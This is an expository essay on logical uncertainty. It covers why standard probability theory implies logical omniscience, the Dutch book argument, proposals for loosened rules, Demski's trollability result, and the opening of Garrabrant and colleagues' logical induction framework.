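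## Why does standard probability theory leave no room for this uncertainty?

Pólya's rule about surprising consequences applies Bayes's theorem to a starting credence, such as 0.5, in a claim that nobody has proved or refuted. Strictly speaking, the standard laws of probability forbid that starting credence. Anyone who obeys them and is certain of the axioms must assign probability 1 to every claim the axioms prove and 0 to every claim they refute, whether or not anyone has found the proof.

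For sentences, the laws are as follows, with P(A) standing for the credence in A:

1. Every credence lies between 0 and 1, and a sentence that logic alone guarantees, such as "A or not A", gets 1.
2. If A and B cannot both be true, P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B).
3. If A and B are logically equivalent, P(A) = P(B).

### From axioms to theorems

Suppose that A implies B. Then B can be true in two ways: either A is true and brings B with it, or A is false and B is true anyway. So B is equivalent to "A, or B without A", and the second and third laws give

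P(B) = P(A) + P(B and not A)

The last term cannot be negative, so P(B) is at least as large as P(A). Credence in a consequence must therefore be at least as high as credence in the premise.

Now let B be a theorem, and let A be all the axioms in its proof, joined by "and". A proof has finitely many steps, so A is a finite sentence. If a reasoner is certain of each axiom, then P(A) = 1, because the chance that at least one axiom is false is no more than the sum of their separate chances of being false, which is zero. Since A implies B, P(B) must also be 1. If the axioms refute a sentence, they prove its negation, so its probability is 0.

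This is logical omniscience, and it applies however long the proof is. A coherent reasoner who was certain of the axioms used in the 17-million-line proof of the Riemann hypothesis would have given the hypothesis a credence of 1 in 1859. The only coherent credence that 1,006,441 is prime was also 1 from the start, so Gowers's 7% broke the laws of probability, and 18% or 27% would have broken them too, even after the checks for small divisors.

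*A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) gives an even starker example. If the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7, then "1 + 1 = 2" logically implies that it is, meaning that the first statement cannot be true without the second. A coherent reasoner must therefore be at least as sure that the digit is a 7 as that 1 + 1 = 2.

Such a reasoner also learns nothing from a proof. Someone who learns a sentence T should change his credence in any other sentence B to

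P(B | T) = P(B and T) / P(T)

If T is a theorem, P(T) was already 1 and P(B and T) was already equal to P(B), so conditioning on T doesn't change the credence in any claim B. Someone who follows the probability axioms might still be surprised to learn that a proof of T has been found, since that is an event in the world, and might think better of the person who found it, but the news could not change their opinion of T.

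A reasoner who follows standard probability theory can be unsure only about undecidable mathematical claims. Most of the claims that mathematicians are unsure about are ones they hope to settle by thinking, and this reasoner has none left to settle that way.

### Zhang's bound on prime gaps

The twin prime conjecture states that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by 2. In 2013 Yitang Zhang proved that infinitely many pairs differ by at most 70 million, the first such proof for any fixed limit. Garrabrant and colleagues recall that the news tempted them to raise their credence in the conjecture, and they ask how large the increase should have been.

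The twin prime conjecture implies Zhang's theorem, because 2 is less than 70 million. By Bayes's theorem, someone who learned of Zhang's proof should have divided their old credence in the conjecture by their old credence in the theorem. Someone who had given the conjecture 0.9 and the theorem 0.95 should have moved to 0.9 / 0.95, or about 0.947, in the conjecture. Someone who trusted the random model of the primes and already gave the conjecture 0.99 could gain at most 0.01. This method seems sensible, but it requires a credence below 1 in a theorem. A coherent reasoner gives every theorem a credence of 1 even before it is proved, so Zhang's proof would not have changed their credence in the conjecture.

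Other mathematicians soon lowered the limit to 600 and then, in 2014, to 246. It stayed there until August 2026, when *Bounded gaps between primes* (Stadlmann, 2026) lowered it to 240 by combining an older theorem about how evenly primes are spread with newer estimates. Chip.pl reports that the company Axiom Math built on Stadlmann's ideas to reach 212 within three days, before OpenAI's model reached 186. Each new limit follows from the twin prime conjecture, but anyone who already believed the conjecture expected all of them to be true, so proving them should have raised credence in it very little. Mathematicians may have learned more from the proofs about how far the known methods can go. According to Quanta Magazine's *Big Question About Primes Proved in Small Number Systems* (2019), they already understood that getting to 2 would take a wholly new idea.

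The same article covers a different kind of evidence. Will Sawin and Mark Shusterman proved a counterpart of the conjecture that replaces whole numbers with polynomials over a finite number system. By Pólya's reasoning about similar claims, this proof should also make the original conjecture more credible. But it could not do so for a coherent reasoner, who would already have been certain of the counterpart because it was a theorem before they proved it.

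### Good, Savage and Hacking

The statistician I. J. Good (1950), in *Probability and the Weighing of Evidence*, noticed the problem in his own theory. He considered the claim that the millionth figure of π is a 7. Nobody had calculated that far, and he thought it natural, at least for betting, to put the probability at about 1/10. But his theory, "in common with most other theories", allowed only 0 or 1. (Jean Guilloud and Martine Bouyer calculated a million decimal places in 1973, and the last of them is a 1, so the coherent answer had been 0.)

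Good thought this problem also had practical importance. Chess players and applied mathematicians often save time by assuming something they consider very likely. For example, people who add up a long series often stop when the last few totals are close together and assume that the final answer is close to them too. This can go wrong, as with 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + …, where the thousandth term changes the total by only a millionth, but the total is still about a thousandth short of the limit, π²/6. Anyone who stops there is relying on a degree of belief about mathematics.

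Good proposed changing one axiom, the rule that equivalent sentences get equal probabilities, so that it would apply only if "you have seen" that they are equivalent. A theorem would then have probability 1 once the reasoner had proved it, but could have had some other value before. Good also noted that beliefs containing a contradiction would become unreasonable only when the contradiction was discovered.

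This permits a credence of 1/10 for the digit of π, but it also permits many others. A person can easily see that the millionth digit must be exactly one of the ten possible digits, so the ten credences have to add up to 1. Giving 0.91 to the digit 7 and 0.01 to each of the others meets that condition just as well as giving 0.1 to each. Garrabrant and colleagues make the same objection to later proposals of this kind, which relax the law until somebody proves the implication but don't specify what the credences should be in the meantime.

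Leonard Savage, one of the founders of the theory of personal probability, raised the problem again in 1967. He noted that a person who has to bet money on a remote digit of π would have to calculate the digit to comply fully with the theory, even if the calculation cost more than the prize. He asked whether the theory could allow for the cost of thinking, or whether any attempt would lead to paradox. The philosopher Ian Hacking took up Savage's remark the same year in *Slightly More Realistic Personal Probability*.

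Suppose the prize for naming the digit is $10. A guess is worth $1 on average and a completed calculation is worth $10, so the calculation is worth doing if it costs less than $9. The standard theory leaves no room for this comparison, because a coherent reasoner already knows the digit and would gain nothing by calculating it. Hacking pointed out that the same difficulty arises wherever one statement follows logically from another, not just with π.

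### The betting argument

The best-known argument for keeping the laws, despite all this, is that a reasoner who breaks them can be sold bets that are sure to lose money. Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti developed it in the 1920s and 1930s. It treats a credence in a claim as the price the reasoner would pay for a share worth $1 if the claim is true and nothing if it is false. If he gives 60% to A and 50% to "not A", a bookmaker can sell him both shares for $1.10. Exactly one of them will pay, so he loses 10 cents whatever happens. Philosophers call such a set of bets a Dutch book, and a reasoner is open to one exactly when his credences break the laws.

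The argument seems to apply to theorems as well. A reasoner who gives 7% to the claim that 1,006,441 is prime will sell a share in it for 7 cents. The bookmaker buys the share and collects $1, so the reasoner loses 93 cents. The number could not have been composite, so this also counts as a guaranteed loss, and the 7% looks just as irrational as the two credences that added up to 110%.

But the two bookmakers need different knowledge. The first only has to add up two prices, and he can profit without knowing whether A is true. The second has to know that the number is prime, because otherwise he couldn't tell whether to buy the share or sell it. Garrabrant and colleagues credit the philosopher Ellery Eells with the point that a bookmaker can run a Dutch book of the second kind if he knows just one logical fact that the reasoner does not.

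The bookmaker's profit depends on how much more he has calculated than the reasoner. Suppose the reasoner prices shares in every number between 1,000,000 and 1,100,000 at 7.2 cents. If the bookmaker buys shares at random, he will break even on average. If he buys only shares in numbers ending in 1, 3, 7 or 9, they are worth 18 cents on average, and he makes nearly 11 cents on each. If he also avoids multiples of 3, the shares are worth 27 cents on average and his profit is nearly 20. With a complete list of primes, he makes almost 93 cents on every share.

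People with inside information about ordinary events can win in the same way. Someone who has peeked at a covered coin can beat anyone who gives even odds on it, but nobody concludes that the even odds were irrational. A defender of the argument can correctly reply that the coin might have landed the other way, whereas the number could not have been composite. But the reasoner can still avoid the loss only by doing the calculation or refusing the bet. In Savage's example, the calculation costs more than the reasoner could win.

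So the argument shows that a person with more computing power can win money from a person with less. It still counts somewhat against the reasoner who gave 60% and 50%, because he could easily have noticed his mistake. But there is no sharp line between his case and the other. Two long sentences can contradict each other in a way that takes hundreds of pages to prove, and then even the first kind of bookmaker needs to be a good mathematician to find the contradiction. Hacking and Eells both wanted a weaker standard that would fault a limited reasoner only for losses he could have avoided, and Garrabrant and colleagues try to provide one by limiting the bettors' computing power.

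### Why no program can be coherent about arithmetic

Even a reasoner with a fast computer and plenty of time could not meet the standard. No program can be certain of Peano arithmetic, the usual axioms for the whole numbers, while also being coherent and able to calculate its credence in any sentence of arithmetic to any number of decimal places. If such a program existed, we could use it to build something that Kurt Gödel and J. Barkley Rosser showed to be impossible.

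Suppose we list all the sentences of arithmetic and go through them in order, accepting either the sentence or its negation each time. The credences in the first sentence and its negation add up to 1, so at least one is above zero. We calculate both to one decimal place, then two, and so on, until one is definitely above zero, and accept that one. We never have to establish that a credence is exactly zero, which no number of decimal places could show.

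The later steps work in the same way. Let C be everything accepted so far, joined by "and", and let S be the next sentence. C has a credence above zero, and

P(C) = P(C and S) + P(C and not S)

so at least one of the two terms on the right is above zero. Calculate both until one of them shows it, and accept S or "not S" accordingly.

The resulting theory settles every sentence. It is consistent, because any contradiction would follow from finitely many accepted sentences, and their joint credence is above zero, while a contradiction has credence zero. It contains every theorem of Peano arithmetic, because the negation of a theorem has credence zero and so would never have been accepted. A program can also decide whether any given sentence belongs to the theory.

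No such theory can exist. If one did, we could write a program Q that checks whether the theory contains the sentence "Q outputs 1". (A program can refer to its own code in this way.) Q outputs 0 if the theory contains that sentence and 1 if it doesn't. Peano's axioms can prove the result of any calculation that finishes, so the theory must contain the correct statement of what Q outputs. If the theory contains "Q outputs 1", then Q outputs 0, and the theory contains that too, so it contradicts itself. If the theory doesn't contain "Q outputs 1", it must contain the negation, because for every sentence, it contains either that sentence or its negation. But then Q does output 1, so the theory must also contain "Q outputs 1", and it contradicts itself again.

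The proof needs both assumptions about the program. Without coherence, a program could assign probability 1 to every sentence, true or false. Without certainty about the axioms, a program could be coherent by assigning probability 1 to the claim that 0 is the only number, since every sentence is easy to check in a world with one number.

### Weaker inductive logics

Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel (2026), in *At the Edge of Putnam's Program*, investigate how much one has to give up to escape results like this. They start from two conditions that the philosopher Hilary Putnam placed on an inductive logic, a system that assigns probabilities to sentences based on evidence. Its language should be rich enough for science, and therefore at least for arithmetic, and its probabilities should be accessible, ideally by computation.

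The system that Haim Gaifman and Marc Snir published in 1982 fails the second condition badly, because it gives probability 1 to every truth of arithmetic, including any that the axioms cannot prove. It also includes Gaifman's condition, under which the probability that all numbers have a property is the limit, as n grows, of the probability that the first n numbers have it. If Goldbach's conjecture is true, a finite calculation confirms it for the first n even numbers, so each of those claims gets probability 1, and so does the conjecture. If it is false, the probability drops to 0 at the first exception.

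Mercier and colleagues show that every true sentence of arithmetic, however complicated, gets probability 1 and every false one gets probability 0. Alfred Tarski proved that no formula of arithmetic can define arithmetical truth, so no formula can define these probabilities and no program can calculate them. Gaifman and Snir knew this and asked only that the probabilities of simple observational sentences be definable, since these determine all the others. Mercier and colleagues find this unsatisfying because it leaves out the mathematical sentences that were the reason for having a rich language.

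Mercier and colleagues prove that Gaifman's condition follows from the other rules as long as those rules cover only the ordinary whole numbers, so dropping the condition is not enough. They therefore require certainty only about what Peano arithmetic proves, which leaves room for uncertainty about other sentences. One can start with the theorems, go through the list of all sentences and accept each one unless the sentences accepted so far refute it. Giving 1 to the accepted sentences and 0 to the others is coherent. Mixing several theories built this way from different starting points gives values in between.

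A program can approach these probabilities by treating a sentence as unrefuted until it finds a refutation and then revising its answer. The answer for any sentence eventually stops changing, but there is no general way to tell when it has. Mercier and colleagues consider this useless for finite beings. Statisticians also use methods that are exact only in the limit, but they usually know how quickly the error shrinks as the sample grows, whereas nobody can know how quickly the program's answers will settle.

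They also prove that one cannot do better while keeping the provability rules. The probabilities are not computable, and no program can even produce ever better lower bounds for all of them. The credences in a sentence and its negation add up to 1, so a lower bound for the negation gives an upper bound for the sentence. A program that kept improving the lower bounds would therefore improve the upper bounds too, and could calculate the probabilities.

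### Coherence as an ideal

A defender of the standard laws can accept all of this and reply that coherence is an ideal. Nobody can play perfect chess, but we can still explain why a move is a blunder by comparing it with perfect play. Likewise, the laws explain why a person who gives 60% to A and 50% to "not A" should change at least one of those numbers, and why a proof should end all doubt about a theorem. On this view, a bounded reasoner should get as close to coherence as time allows.

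"Close" is hard to define. Suppose T is a theorem that nobody has proved yet, and someone gives credence 0.9 to T and 0.3 to "not T". These add up to 1.2, and she can bring the sum down to the required 1 by lowering the first credence to 0.7 or the second to 0.1. Lowering the first moves her further from the ideal credence in T, which is 1, but she can't tell that until she knows whether T is true.

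Measuring the distance from the ideal credences also gives odd results. The number 1,006,439 is two less than Gowers's prime. A reasoner who starts with a 7% credence that it is prime raises this to 27%, as with Gowers's number, after finding that 2, 3 and 5 do not divide it. He then finds that it equals 7 × 143,777. The ideal credence was 0 all along, so although his earlier revision was a correct response to what he had found, it left him further from the ideal than if he had made no checks and stayed at 7%.

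Averaging over many numbers removes this oddity, since the reasoner who checks for small divisors gets a better Brier score in the long run. But the average depends on which numbers we include, and computing it requires the answers the reasoner lacks. It also leaves out the effort of checking, which was Savage's original complaint. Garber, Gaifman and others have tried to loosen the laws to fit a reasoner who has not yet drawn every conclusion. To explain why 27% was the right credence just before he tried 7, such a theory must include the calculations he had already done, which the standard laws leave out.

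## Can the rules of probability be loosened for a reasoner with limited time?

Pierre de Fermat stated in the 17th century that every prime that leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 4 is the sum of two square numbers. For example, 13 is 4 + 9. Imagine someone who has never heard of this theorem and is considering 1,006,441, which also leaves a remainder of 1. He has found that it isn't divisible by 2, 3 or 5, so he gives it a 27% chance of being prime. He also knows that about 21% of the whole numbers near one million are sums of two squares, so he gives it a 21% chance of being one. Fermat's theorem makes these credences incoherent, because a claim cannot be more likely than something it implies. But he has no way to notice this, and each credence is reasonable given what he knows.

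Several philosophers have proposed looser versions of the rules of probability that he would not have broken. These versions keep most of the usual rules but apply them only to what the reasoner has worked out.

### A limited set of sentences

Haim Gaifman's version, in *Reasoning with Limited Resources and Assigning Probabilities to Arithmetical Statements* (2004), requires coherence only over a limited set of sentences. A proof counts only if every sentence in it belongs to the set. Suppose the set at first contains "1,006,441 is prime", "1,006,441 is a sum of two squares" and their combinations. No proof inside the set connects the two claims, so the reasoner may treat them as independent, as in the first column of numbers below.

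He then reads about Fermat's theorem and adds it to the set, along with the fact about the remainder. The set now contains a short proof that if the number is prime, it is a sum of two squares. The probability of "prime but not a sum of two squares" must therefore drop to zero, and he must move its 21.3% to the other combinations. The table shows two ways to do this.

| | Before | After: rescale the rest | After: keep "prime" at 27% |
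|---|---|---|---|
| Prime and a sum of two squares | 5.7% | 7.2% | 27.0% |
| Prime, not a sum of two squares | 21.3% | 0% | 0% |
| Not prime, a sum of two squares | 15.3% | 19.5% | 15.3% |
| Neither | 57.7% | 73.3% | 57.7% |
| **Total for "prime"** | 27.0% | 7.2% | 27.0% |
| **Total for "a sum of two squares"** | 21.0% | 26.7% | 42.3% |

Rescaling is what the standard rule for learning recommends if he treats the news as "either the number is not prime or it is a sum of two squares". But it cuts the credence in "prime" to 7%, and Fermat's theorem gives no reason to think that primes are rarer than he supposed. Keeping 27% seems right. Coherence over the set allows both answers and everything in between. (The number does turn out to be a sum of two squares, 435² + 904².)

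Daniel Garber had proposed a different device in 1983. He wanted to explain how scientists can learn that a theory entails something they already knew. In 1915 Einstein worked out that general relativity accounts for a drift in Mercury's orbit that astronomers had measured decades earlier. He made no new observation, but the discovery greatly strengthened the case for his theory. Garber treats "A entails B" as a separate sentence with no internal structure, so that a reasoner can give it a credence between 0 and 1 and later learn that it is true. One rule ties the sentence to its meaning:

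P(A and "A entails B" and B) = P(A and "A entails B")

In other words, the reasoner must be certain that if A is true and A entails B, then B is true.

This device can give the sensible answer about 1,006,441. If the reasoner considers the entailment just as likely whether or not the number is prime, learning of it leaves his credence in "prime" at 27% and raises his credence in "a sum of two squares" to at least 27%. But Garber's rules don't require him to start with that judgment, and with other starting credences, learning of the entailment would raise or lower his credence in "prime".

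Garber's reasoner must also still be certain of every sentence that is true purely because of how "and", "or" and "not" combine its parts. Skipper and Bjerring, in *Bayesianism for non-ideal agents*, cite Ellery Eells's objection that some of these sentences are extremely complex. Fifty basic sentences can be true or false in about 10^15 combinations, and checking whether a compound sentence holds in all of them is essentially the same problem as 3-SAT. Skipper and Bjerring add that people are limited by their capacity to reason in the vocabulary they have, rather than by the size of that vocabulary.

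### Counting steps and suppositions

Skipper and Bjerring explain that a natural compromise, demanding coherence only across obvious steps such as inferring A from "A and B", still amounts to demanding full coherence. Every proof is a chain of obvious steps, so if credence can never fall from one step to the next, it can never fall from the beginning of a proof to the end.

Skipper and Bjerring therefore describe what the reasoner can come to believe, instead of setting conditions on what he believes at any one moment. A sentence A *n-entails* B if he can get from A to B in at most n applications of his rules of inference. From "(A and B) and (A and B)" he can infer "A and B" in one step and A in two, so the long sentence 2-entails A but does not 1-entail it. They prove that if A n-entails B and his credence in A is x, then he can bring his credence in B to at least x with at most n steps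 of reasoning. Similarly, he can become certain of any logical truth he can prove in n steps.

Their model uses "worlds", an idea from the philosopher Jaakko Hintikka. Some of these worlds are impossible. An impossible world is a list of sentences, which may be incomplete or contradictory. The credence in a sentence is the total probability of the worlds where it is true. Reasoning adds sentences to the impossible worlds' lists, so it can raise a credence in an arithmetical claim but can never lower one. Someone who discovers that 1,006,439 is 7 × 143,777 can become certain that it is not prime, but his credence that it is prime stays at 27%. To fix this, the model would have to discard worlds once they turn out to be contradictory.

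Baldi and Hosni (2020), in *Depth-bounded Belief functions*, allow for a reasoner's limited effort, which they measure by how many nested suppositions he has to make. At depth 0 he uses only information he already has, so from "p or q" and "not p" he can infer q. At depth 1 he can also choose a sentence, work out what follows if it is true and if it is false, and accept whatever follows in both cases. If he knows nothing about p, he cannot derive "p or not p" at depth 0, but he can at depth 1, because it follows both from p and from "not p". At any fixed depth, a computer can check such inferences quickly, since the problem is in P.

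The reasoner divides one unit of belief among the sentences that express his evidence, and can leave part of it unassigned. If m(α) is the share he gives to sentence α, his belief in φ at depth k is

Bₖ(φ) = the sum of m(α) over every α from which φ follows at depth k

and the plausibility of φ is 1 − Bₖ(not φ). Belief and plausibility are the two ends of an interval, which takes the place of a single credence.

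Suppose a website rejects someone's login and says that the username or the password is wrong. He trusts the message to degree 0.8 and leaves 0.2 unassigned. At depth 0, his belief in "username or password" is 0.8, but his belief in "password or username" is 0, because even swapping the order takes a supposition, which depth 0 doesn't allow. At depth 1, both beliefs are 0.8.

If the evidence contains no hidden contradiction, deeper reasoning never widens the interval, but it does not always narrow it. Baldi and Hosni give an example with two claims, p and q, and nine equally weighted states of information: nothing at all, p, "not p", q, "not q" and the four ways of settling both. For "p or not p", the interval runs from 6/9 to 1 at depth 0 and narrows to the single value 1 at depth 1. For "p or q", it runs from 5/9 to 8/9 at every depth, because the reasoner lacks information that deeper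 reasoning cannot supply. When deeper reasoning shows that a piece of evidence contradicts itself, the reasoner redistributes its weight among the other pieces in proportion to their own weights. The system handles only sentences built with words like "and" and "not", so it cannot analyse a claim about every prime.

### How incoherent is too incoherent?

A theory could also keep the usual laws and measure how badly a reasoner breaks them. Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane (2002), in *Measures of incoherence*, do this by asking how much a bookmaker could be sure to win from him. Since anyone can double a loss by doubling the bets, they divide the guaranteed loss by the size of the bets:

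rate of incoherence = the largest possible value of (guaranteed loss ÷ size of the bets)

In one example, a person gives 60% to A and 60% to "not A". A bookmaker sells him a $1 share in each for a total of $1.20, and exactly one share pays, so he is sure to lose 20 cents. Taking the stake to be the amount a share can pay, the guaranteed loss is 0.1 of the combined stakes of $2, or 0.2 of the larger single stake. Unequal stakes give the bookmaker a lower rate. With $1.20 on A and $1 on "not A", the guaranteed loss is 12 cents on combined stakes of $2.20, a rate of about 0.05. If one stake is at least one and a half times the other, no loss is guaranteed.

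The person who gave 27% to "prime" and 21% to "a sum of two squares" is much less incoherent. A bookmaker who knows Fermat's theorem can sell him a share in the first claim for 27 cents and buy a share in the second from him for 21 cents. The person is then sure to lose at least 6 cents on $2 of stakes, a rate of 0.03.

This calculation treats only Fermat's theorem as known. A bookmaker who also knew that the number was prime could buy a share in "prime" for 27 cents and collect $1, which is a rate of 0.73. Schervish and colleagues' other main option is to measure the size of a bet by the most the reasoner could lose on it. The rate is then 1, and it would also be 1 if he had given the claim 99%. By that measure, even slight doubt about a theorem is as incoherent as near-certainty that it is false.

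In *Rates of Incoherence and IP Theory (again!)* (2019), Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane proposed using these rates as a guide to uncertainty about logic and mathematics, in reply to Savage's challenge about the digits of π. The rates can show that one set of credences is worse than another, but not which of two equally coherent sets is better. The person who gave 60% to both A and "not A" could reduce his rate to zero by switching to 50% and 50%, or to 99% and 1%.

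### Spreading belief over complete theories

In another family of proposals, the reasoner starts with a probability distribution over complete theories. A complete theory contains, for every sentence, either that sentence or its negation. Whenever somebody proves a theorem, the reasoner discards the theories that contain its negation and rescales the probabilities of the rest. Abram Demski (2012), Marcus Hutter and colleagues (2013) and Paul Christiano (2014) developed early versions.

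*An Untrollable Mathematician* describes Demski's version, which builds a theory by drawing sentences at random from a distribution μ that gives every sentence some chance of selection. The drawing continues forever, and any sentence that contradicts those already accepted is rejected. The credence in a sentence is the probability that it appears somewhere in the resulting sequence.

No program can recognise every contradiction, so a version that a computer can run rejects only those it can find by checking combinations of true and false. It would reject "not B" after drawing A and "A implies B", but it might accept the axioms of arithmetic together with "1,006,441 is composite". The reasoner can therefore be unsure whether the number is prime until he sees a proof.

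### Moving a credence with true theorems

Demski later found a serious problem with this approach, which he describes in *All Mathematicians are Trollable*. Someone he calls a troll can push the reasoner's credence in an unsettled claim as high or as low as they like by choosing which theorems to show and in what order, even if all the theorems are true.

The simplest version of the result, mainly due to Scott Garrabrant, assumes that a program can calculate all the reasoner's credences, that they obey the laws of probability for "and", "or" and "not", and that no theorem of Peano arithmetic has a credence of 0. The troll can then manipulate the reasoner's credence in any claim x for which it is strictly between 0 and 1.

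The troll first looks for a theorem t that the reasoner would consider no more than 50% likely if he were sure of x. Such a theorem must exist, because otherwise P(t | x) would be above 1/2 for every theorem t and below 1/2 for every sentence that the axioms refute, and a program could use these credences to separate the two groups. No program can do that for all sentences, for the same reason that no program can be coherent about arithmetic.

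The troll then proves "x implies t" to the reasoner. This is a theorem because t is one, and anything implies a true statement. In the theories where x is false, "x implies t" is automatically true, so the reasoner keeps them all. Where x is true, he keeps only the theories that also contain t. These have a total probability of

P(x and t) ≤ ½ × P(x)

so the odds on x fall by at least half. The troll can repeat this with a new theorem each time. After ten rounds, a credence of 50% is below 0.1%. To raise it again, the troll uses the same method on "not x".

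In the table of credences about 1,006,441, for example, the reasoner thought the number had only a 21% chance of being a sum of two squares if it was prime, so rescaling after he learned Fermat's theorem cut his credence in "prime" from 27% to 7%. Demski compares this to losing some faith in the axiom of choice, a standard axiom of set theory, on learning that it implies the Banach-Tarski paradox, in which a ball is cut into a few pieces and reassembled into two balls of the same size. Losing confidence this way can be reasonable, but the troll can make it happen for any unsettled claim by choosing consequences that happen to look unlikely.

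If x is provable, its credence reaches 1 when somebody proves it, but until then the troll can keep it near 0. For some undecidable sentences, the credence can swing back and forth forever. A reasoner might even do this to himself by choosing badly which proofs to look for.

Demski had been studying a reasoner who updates on "t is provable" instead of t. He wanted the reasoner to respond to each proof in a way the reasoner's earlier self would have endorsed, but left open whether the credences would settle down. A modified version of the troll's method works on this reasoner too. It can push the credence in x down if the reasoner gives "x is irrefutable" a probability strictly between 0 and 1, and up if he gives "x is provable" such a probability. In *Questioning GLS-Coherence*, Demski called the assumptions behind this way of updating highly questionable.

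### A mathematician who expects random theorems

If someone draws balls from a pit and shows you only the blue ones, you learn little about how many are red. A colleague of Demski's suggested that the reasoner should likewise consider how the troll chooses theorems. Sam Eisenstat found a simple way to include their source in the calculation, though his reasoner assumes that the theorems arrive at random.

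Eisenstat reinterprets the order of the draws in Demski's lottery as the order in which the reasoner learns things. If the tenth theorem the reasoner sees is "x implies t", he updates on the fact that this sentence was drawn tenth, not just on its truth. He always expects the next sentence to be a fresh draw from μ, excluding any that would contradict what he has seen. As long as x is unsettled, the probability that it comes next is at least μ(x), so his credence in x can't fall below μ(x). By the same argument, his credence in x can't rise above 1 − μ(not x).

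His credences also settle in the long run. For any sentence x, some finite group of sentences is large enough that the lottery will almost certainly draw x or "not x" before it draws any unsettled sentence outside the group. A finite group has only finitely many combinations of true and false, so at some point the reasoner has ruled out all the combinations he ever will. After that, new theorems hardly affect his credence in x. If he eventually sees every theorem of Peano arithmetic, his final credences are coherent with it and don't depend on the order in which the theorems appeared.

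The limits on the troll are very loose, however. A commenter on *An Untrollable Mathematician Illustrated* points out that the probabilities in μ add up to 1, so fewer than 100 sentences can have a μ above 1%. For nearly all the others, the guarantee still allows a troll to move the credence between 1% and 99%. Eisenstat's reasoner also keeps expecting the next theorem to be a random draw, however many one-sided theorems he sees. *Further Progress on a Bayesian Version of Logical Uncertainty* extends the method so that the reasoner can also reject sequences that conflict with the output of a program he trusts. Logical induction instead avoids trolling by giving up the rule that one must learn from a proof by discarding and rescaling.

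### Which number should the reasoner start with?

Before calculating anything, Gowers gave 1,006,441 a 7% chance of being prime. The systems of Garber, Gaifman, and Skipper and Bjerring allow this estimate, but they would also allow 70%. In Baldi and Hosni's system, the interval depends on how the reasoner chooses to divide his belief among his evidence.

Demski's lottery produces a credence, but it depends on μ. Suppose μ gives each sentence half the chance of a sentence one symbol shorter. "Not prime" is one symbol longer than "prime", so if we ignore other sentences that could settle the question indirectly, the lottery is twice as likely to draw "1,006,441 is prime" first, and the credence is 2/3. If the language instead had a basic symbol for "composite" and expressed "prime" as "not composite", the credence would be 1/3. Seeing which other numbers are prime might bring it closer to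 7%, but Eisenstat's convergence result doesn't guarantee this, because it describes the credences after all the theorems have appeared, including the theorem that 1,006,441 is prime.

*Elementary Logic in Linear Space* (Huang, 2020) starts from descriptions of possible worlds instead of individual sentences. Each description states which kinds of things exist and how they are related, up to a chosen level of detail. A reasoner can spread "plausibility" over the descriptions, and deduction moves it between them without changing the total. But some descriptions contain hidden contradictions that no general method can detect, and there are far too many descriptions to examine one by one. For a language with one relation between pairs of things, there are four descriptions at the first level of detail and 2^512, a number with 155 digits, at the second. How much plausibility each description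 gets also depends on the chosen vocabulary.

Defenders of the looser rules can reply that a theory of rationality only has to provide rules for consistency. De Finetti took this view of ordinary probability, whose rules don't determine the chance of rain tomorrow, just as logic doesn't determine which premises to believe. Skipper and Bjerring defend their own theory on a related question in a similar way. Franz Berto and Mark Jago had objected that it describes which inferences a reasoner can make but not which ones he should. Skipper and Bjerring reply that someone who made every inference he could would fill his mind with trivialities, and that choosing among inferences, like choosing which evidence to collect, is not a job for formal theory.

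This is a fair reply about the order in which to work things out, and it may also be fair about a one-off conjecture, where nobody can show that 80% is better than 90%. It is much less convincing for the primes. Someone who gives every whole number between 1,000,000 and 1,100,000 a credence of 2/3 of being prime would have an average Brier score of about 0.42, compared with 0.067 for someone who gives each 7.2% (lower is better). The first person could discover the problem by testing a few dozen of the numbers. But if he regards each number as independent of the others, he can still give the next one 2/3 and remain consistent.

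## Can a market of simple bettors learn to judge mathematical claims?

Suppose a person gives every whole number near one million a 2/3 chance of being prime, and will buy or sell, for 67 cents, a share that pays $1 if a given number is prime. A trader who has counted a few primes can sell him a share for each of these numbers and keep about 60 cents a share on average.

In their 2016 theory of logical induction, Garrabrant and colleagues judge a reasoner by losses like these. They define a logical inductor as a sequence of credences that no efficiently computable betting strategy can exploit without limit. This demand is weaker than the one in the betting argument for the ordinary laws of probability. They also give an algorithm that produces such credences for every sentence of arithmetic.

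### Proofs, prices and traders

The theory divides time into days. Each day a program called the deductive process adds theorems to a list, and never removes any. In the standard example, the list for day n holds every theorem of Peano arithmetic that has a proof of at most n characters. Garrabrant and colleagues also suggest picturing a community of mathematicians who submit machine-checked proofs to a shared database. Every day the reasoner publishes a price between $0 and $1 for each sentence and must buy or sell shares in the sentence at that price. The price is also the reasoner's credence in the sentence.

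A trader is a program that places orders. On day n it may run for a number of steps that grows no faster than some fixed power of n, so it gets more time each day but not enough for a search whose length doubles daily. Its order is a formula that calculates how many shares to buy or sell from the prices so far, including that day's. One simple trader compares the prices of a sentence A and "not not A", which means the same thing. It buys as many shares of the cheaper sentence as the difference in price and sells the same number of the more expensive one. If the prices are 50 cents and 30 cents, it trades 0.2 shares of each and makes 4 cents whether or not A is true.

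The formulas may use addition, multiplication, the larger of two numbers and a restricted kind of division, so the size of an order never jumps when a price changes slightly. If orders could jump, a trader could exploit a sentence such as "the price of this sentence today is below 50 cents", which can be written in arithmetic. The trader would buy a share at every price below 50 cents and sell one at every other price. It would profit at any price, so no price would make it stop trading. If its orders have to change gradually from buying to selling, there is a price in between at which it does neither.

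### What counts as exploiting the prices

Shares in an unsettled sentence have no agreed value, so the theory calculates what a trader's holdings would be worth in every "world" that the listed theorems leave open. Each of these worlds marks every sentence true or false, following the rules for "and", "or" and "not", and marks every listed theorem true. It may still contradict arithmetic in ways that the listed theorems are not yet enough to show. For any finite set of sentences, a program can find the open worlds by checking each combination of true and false.

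Garrabrant and colleagues imagine a trader that buys four shares of "1 + 1 = 2" at 90 cents, sells three of "1 + 1 ≠ 2" at 5 cents and sells one of Goldbach's conjecture at 98 cents, for a net cost of $2.47. Before the process lists "1 + 1 = 2", there is an open world in which that sentence is false and Goldbach's conjecture is true. In that world, the four shares are worthless and the trader owes $4 on the shares it sold, so it is down $6.47. Once the process lists "1 + 1 = 2", the trader is ahead by 53 cents if Goldbach's conjecture is true and by $1.53 if it is false.

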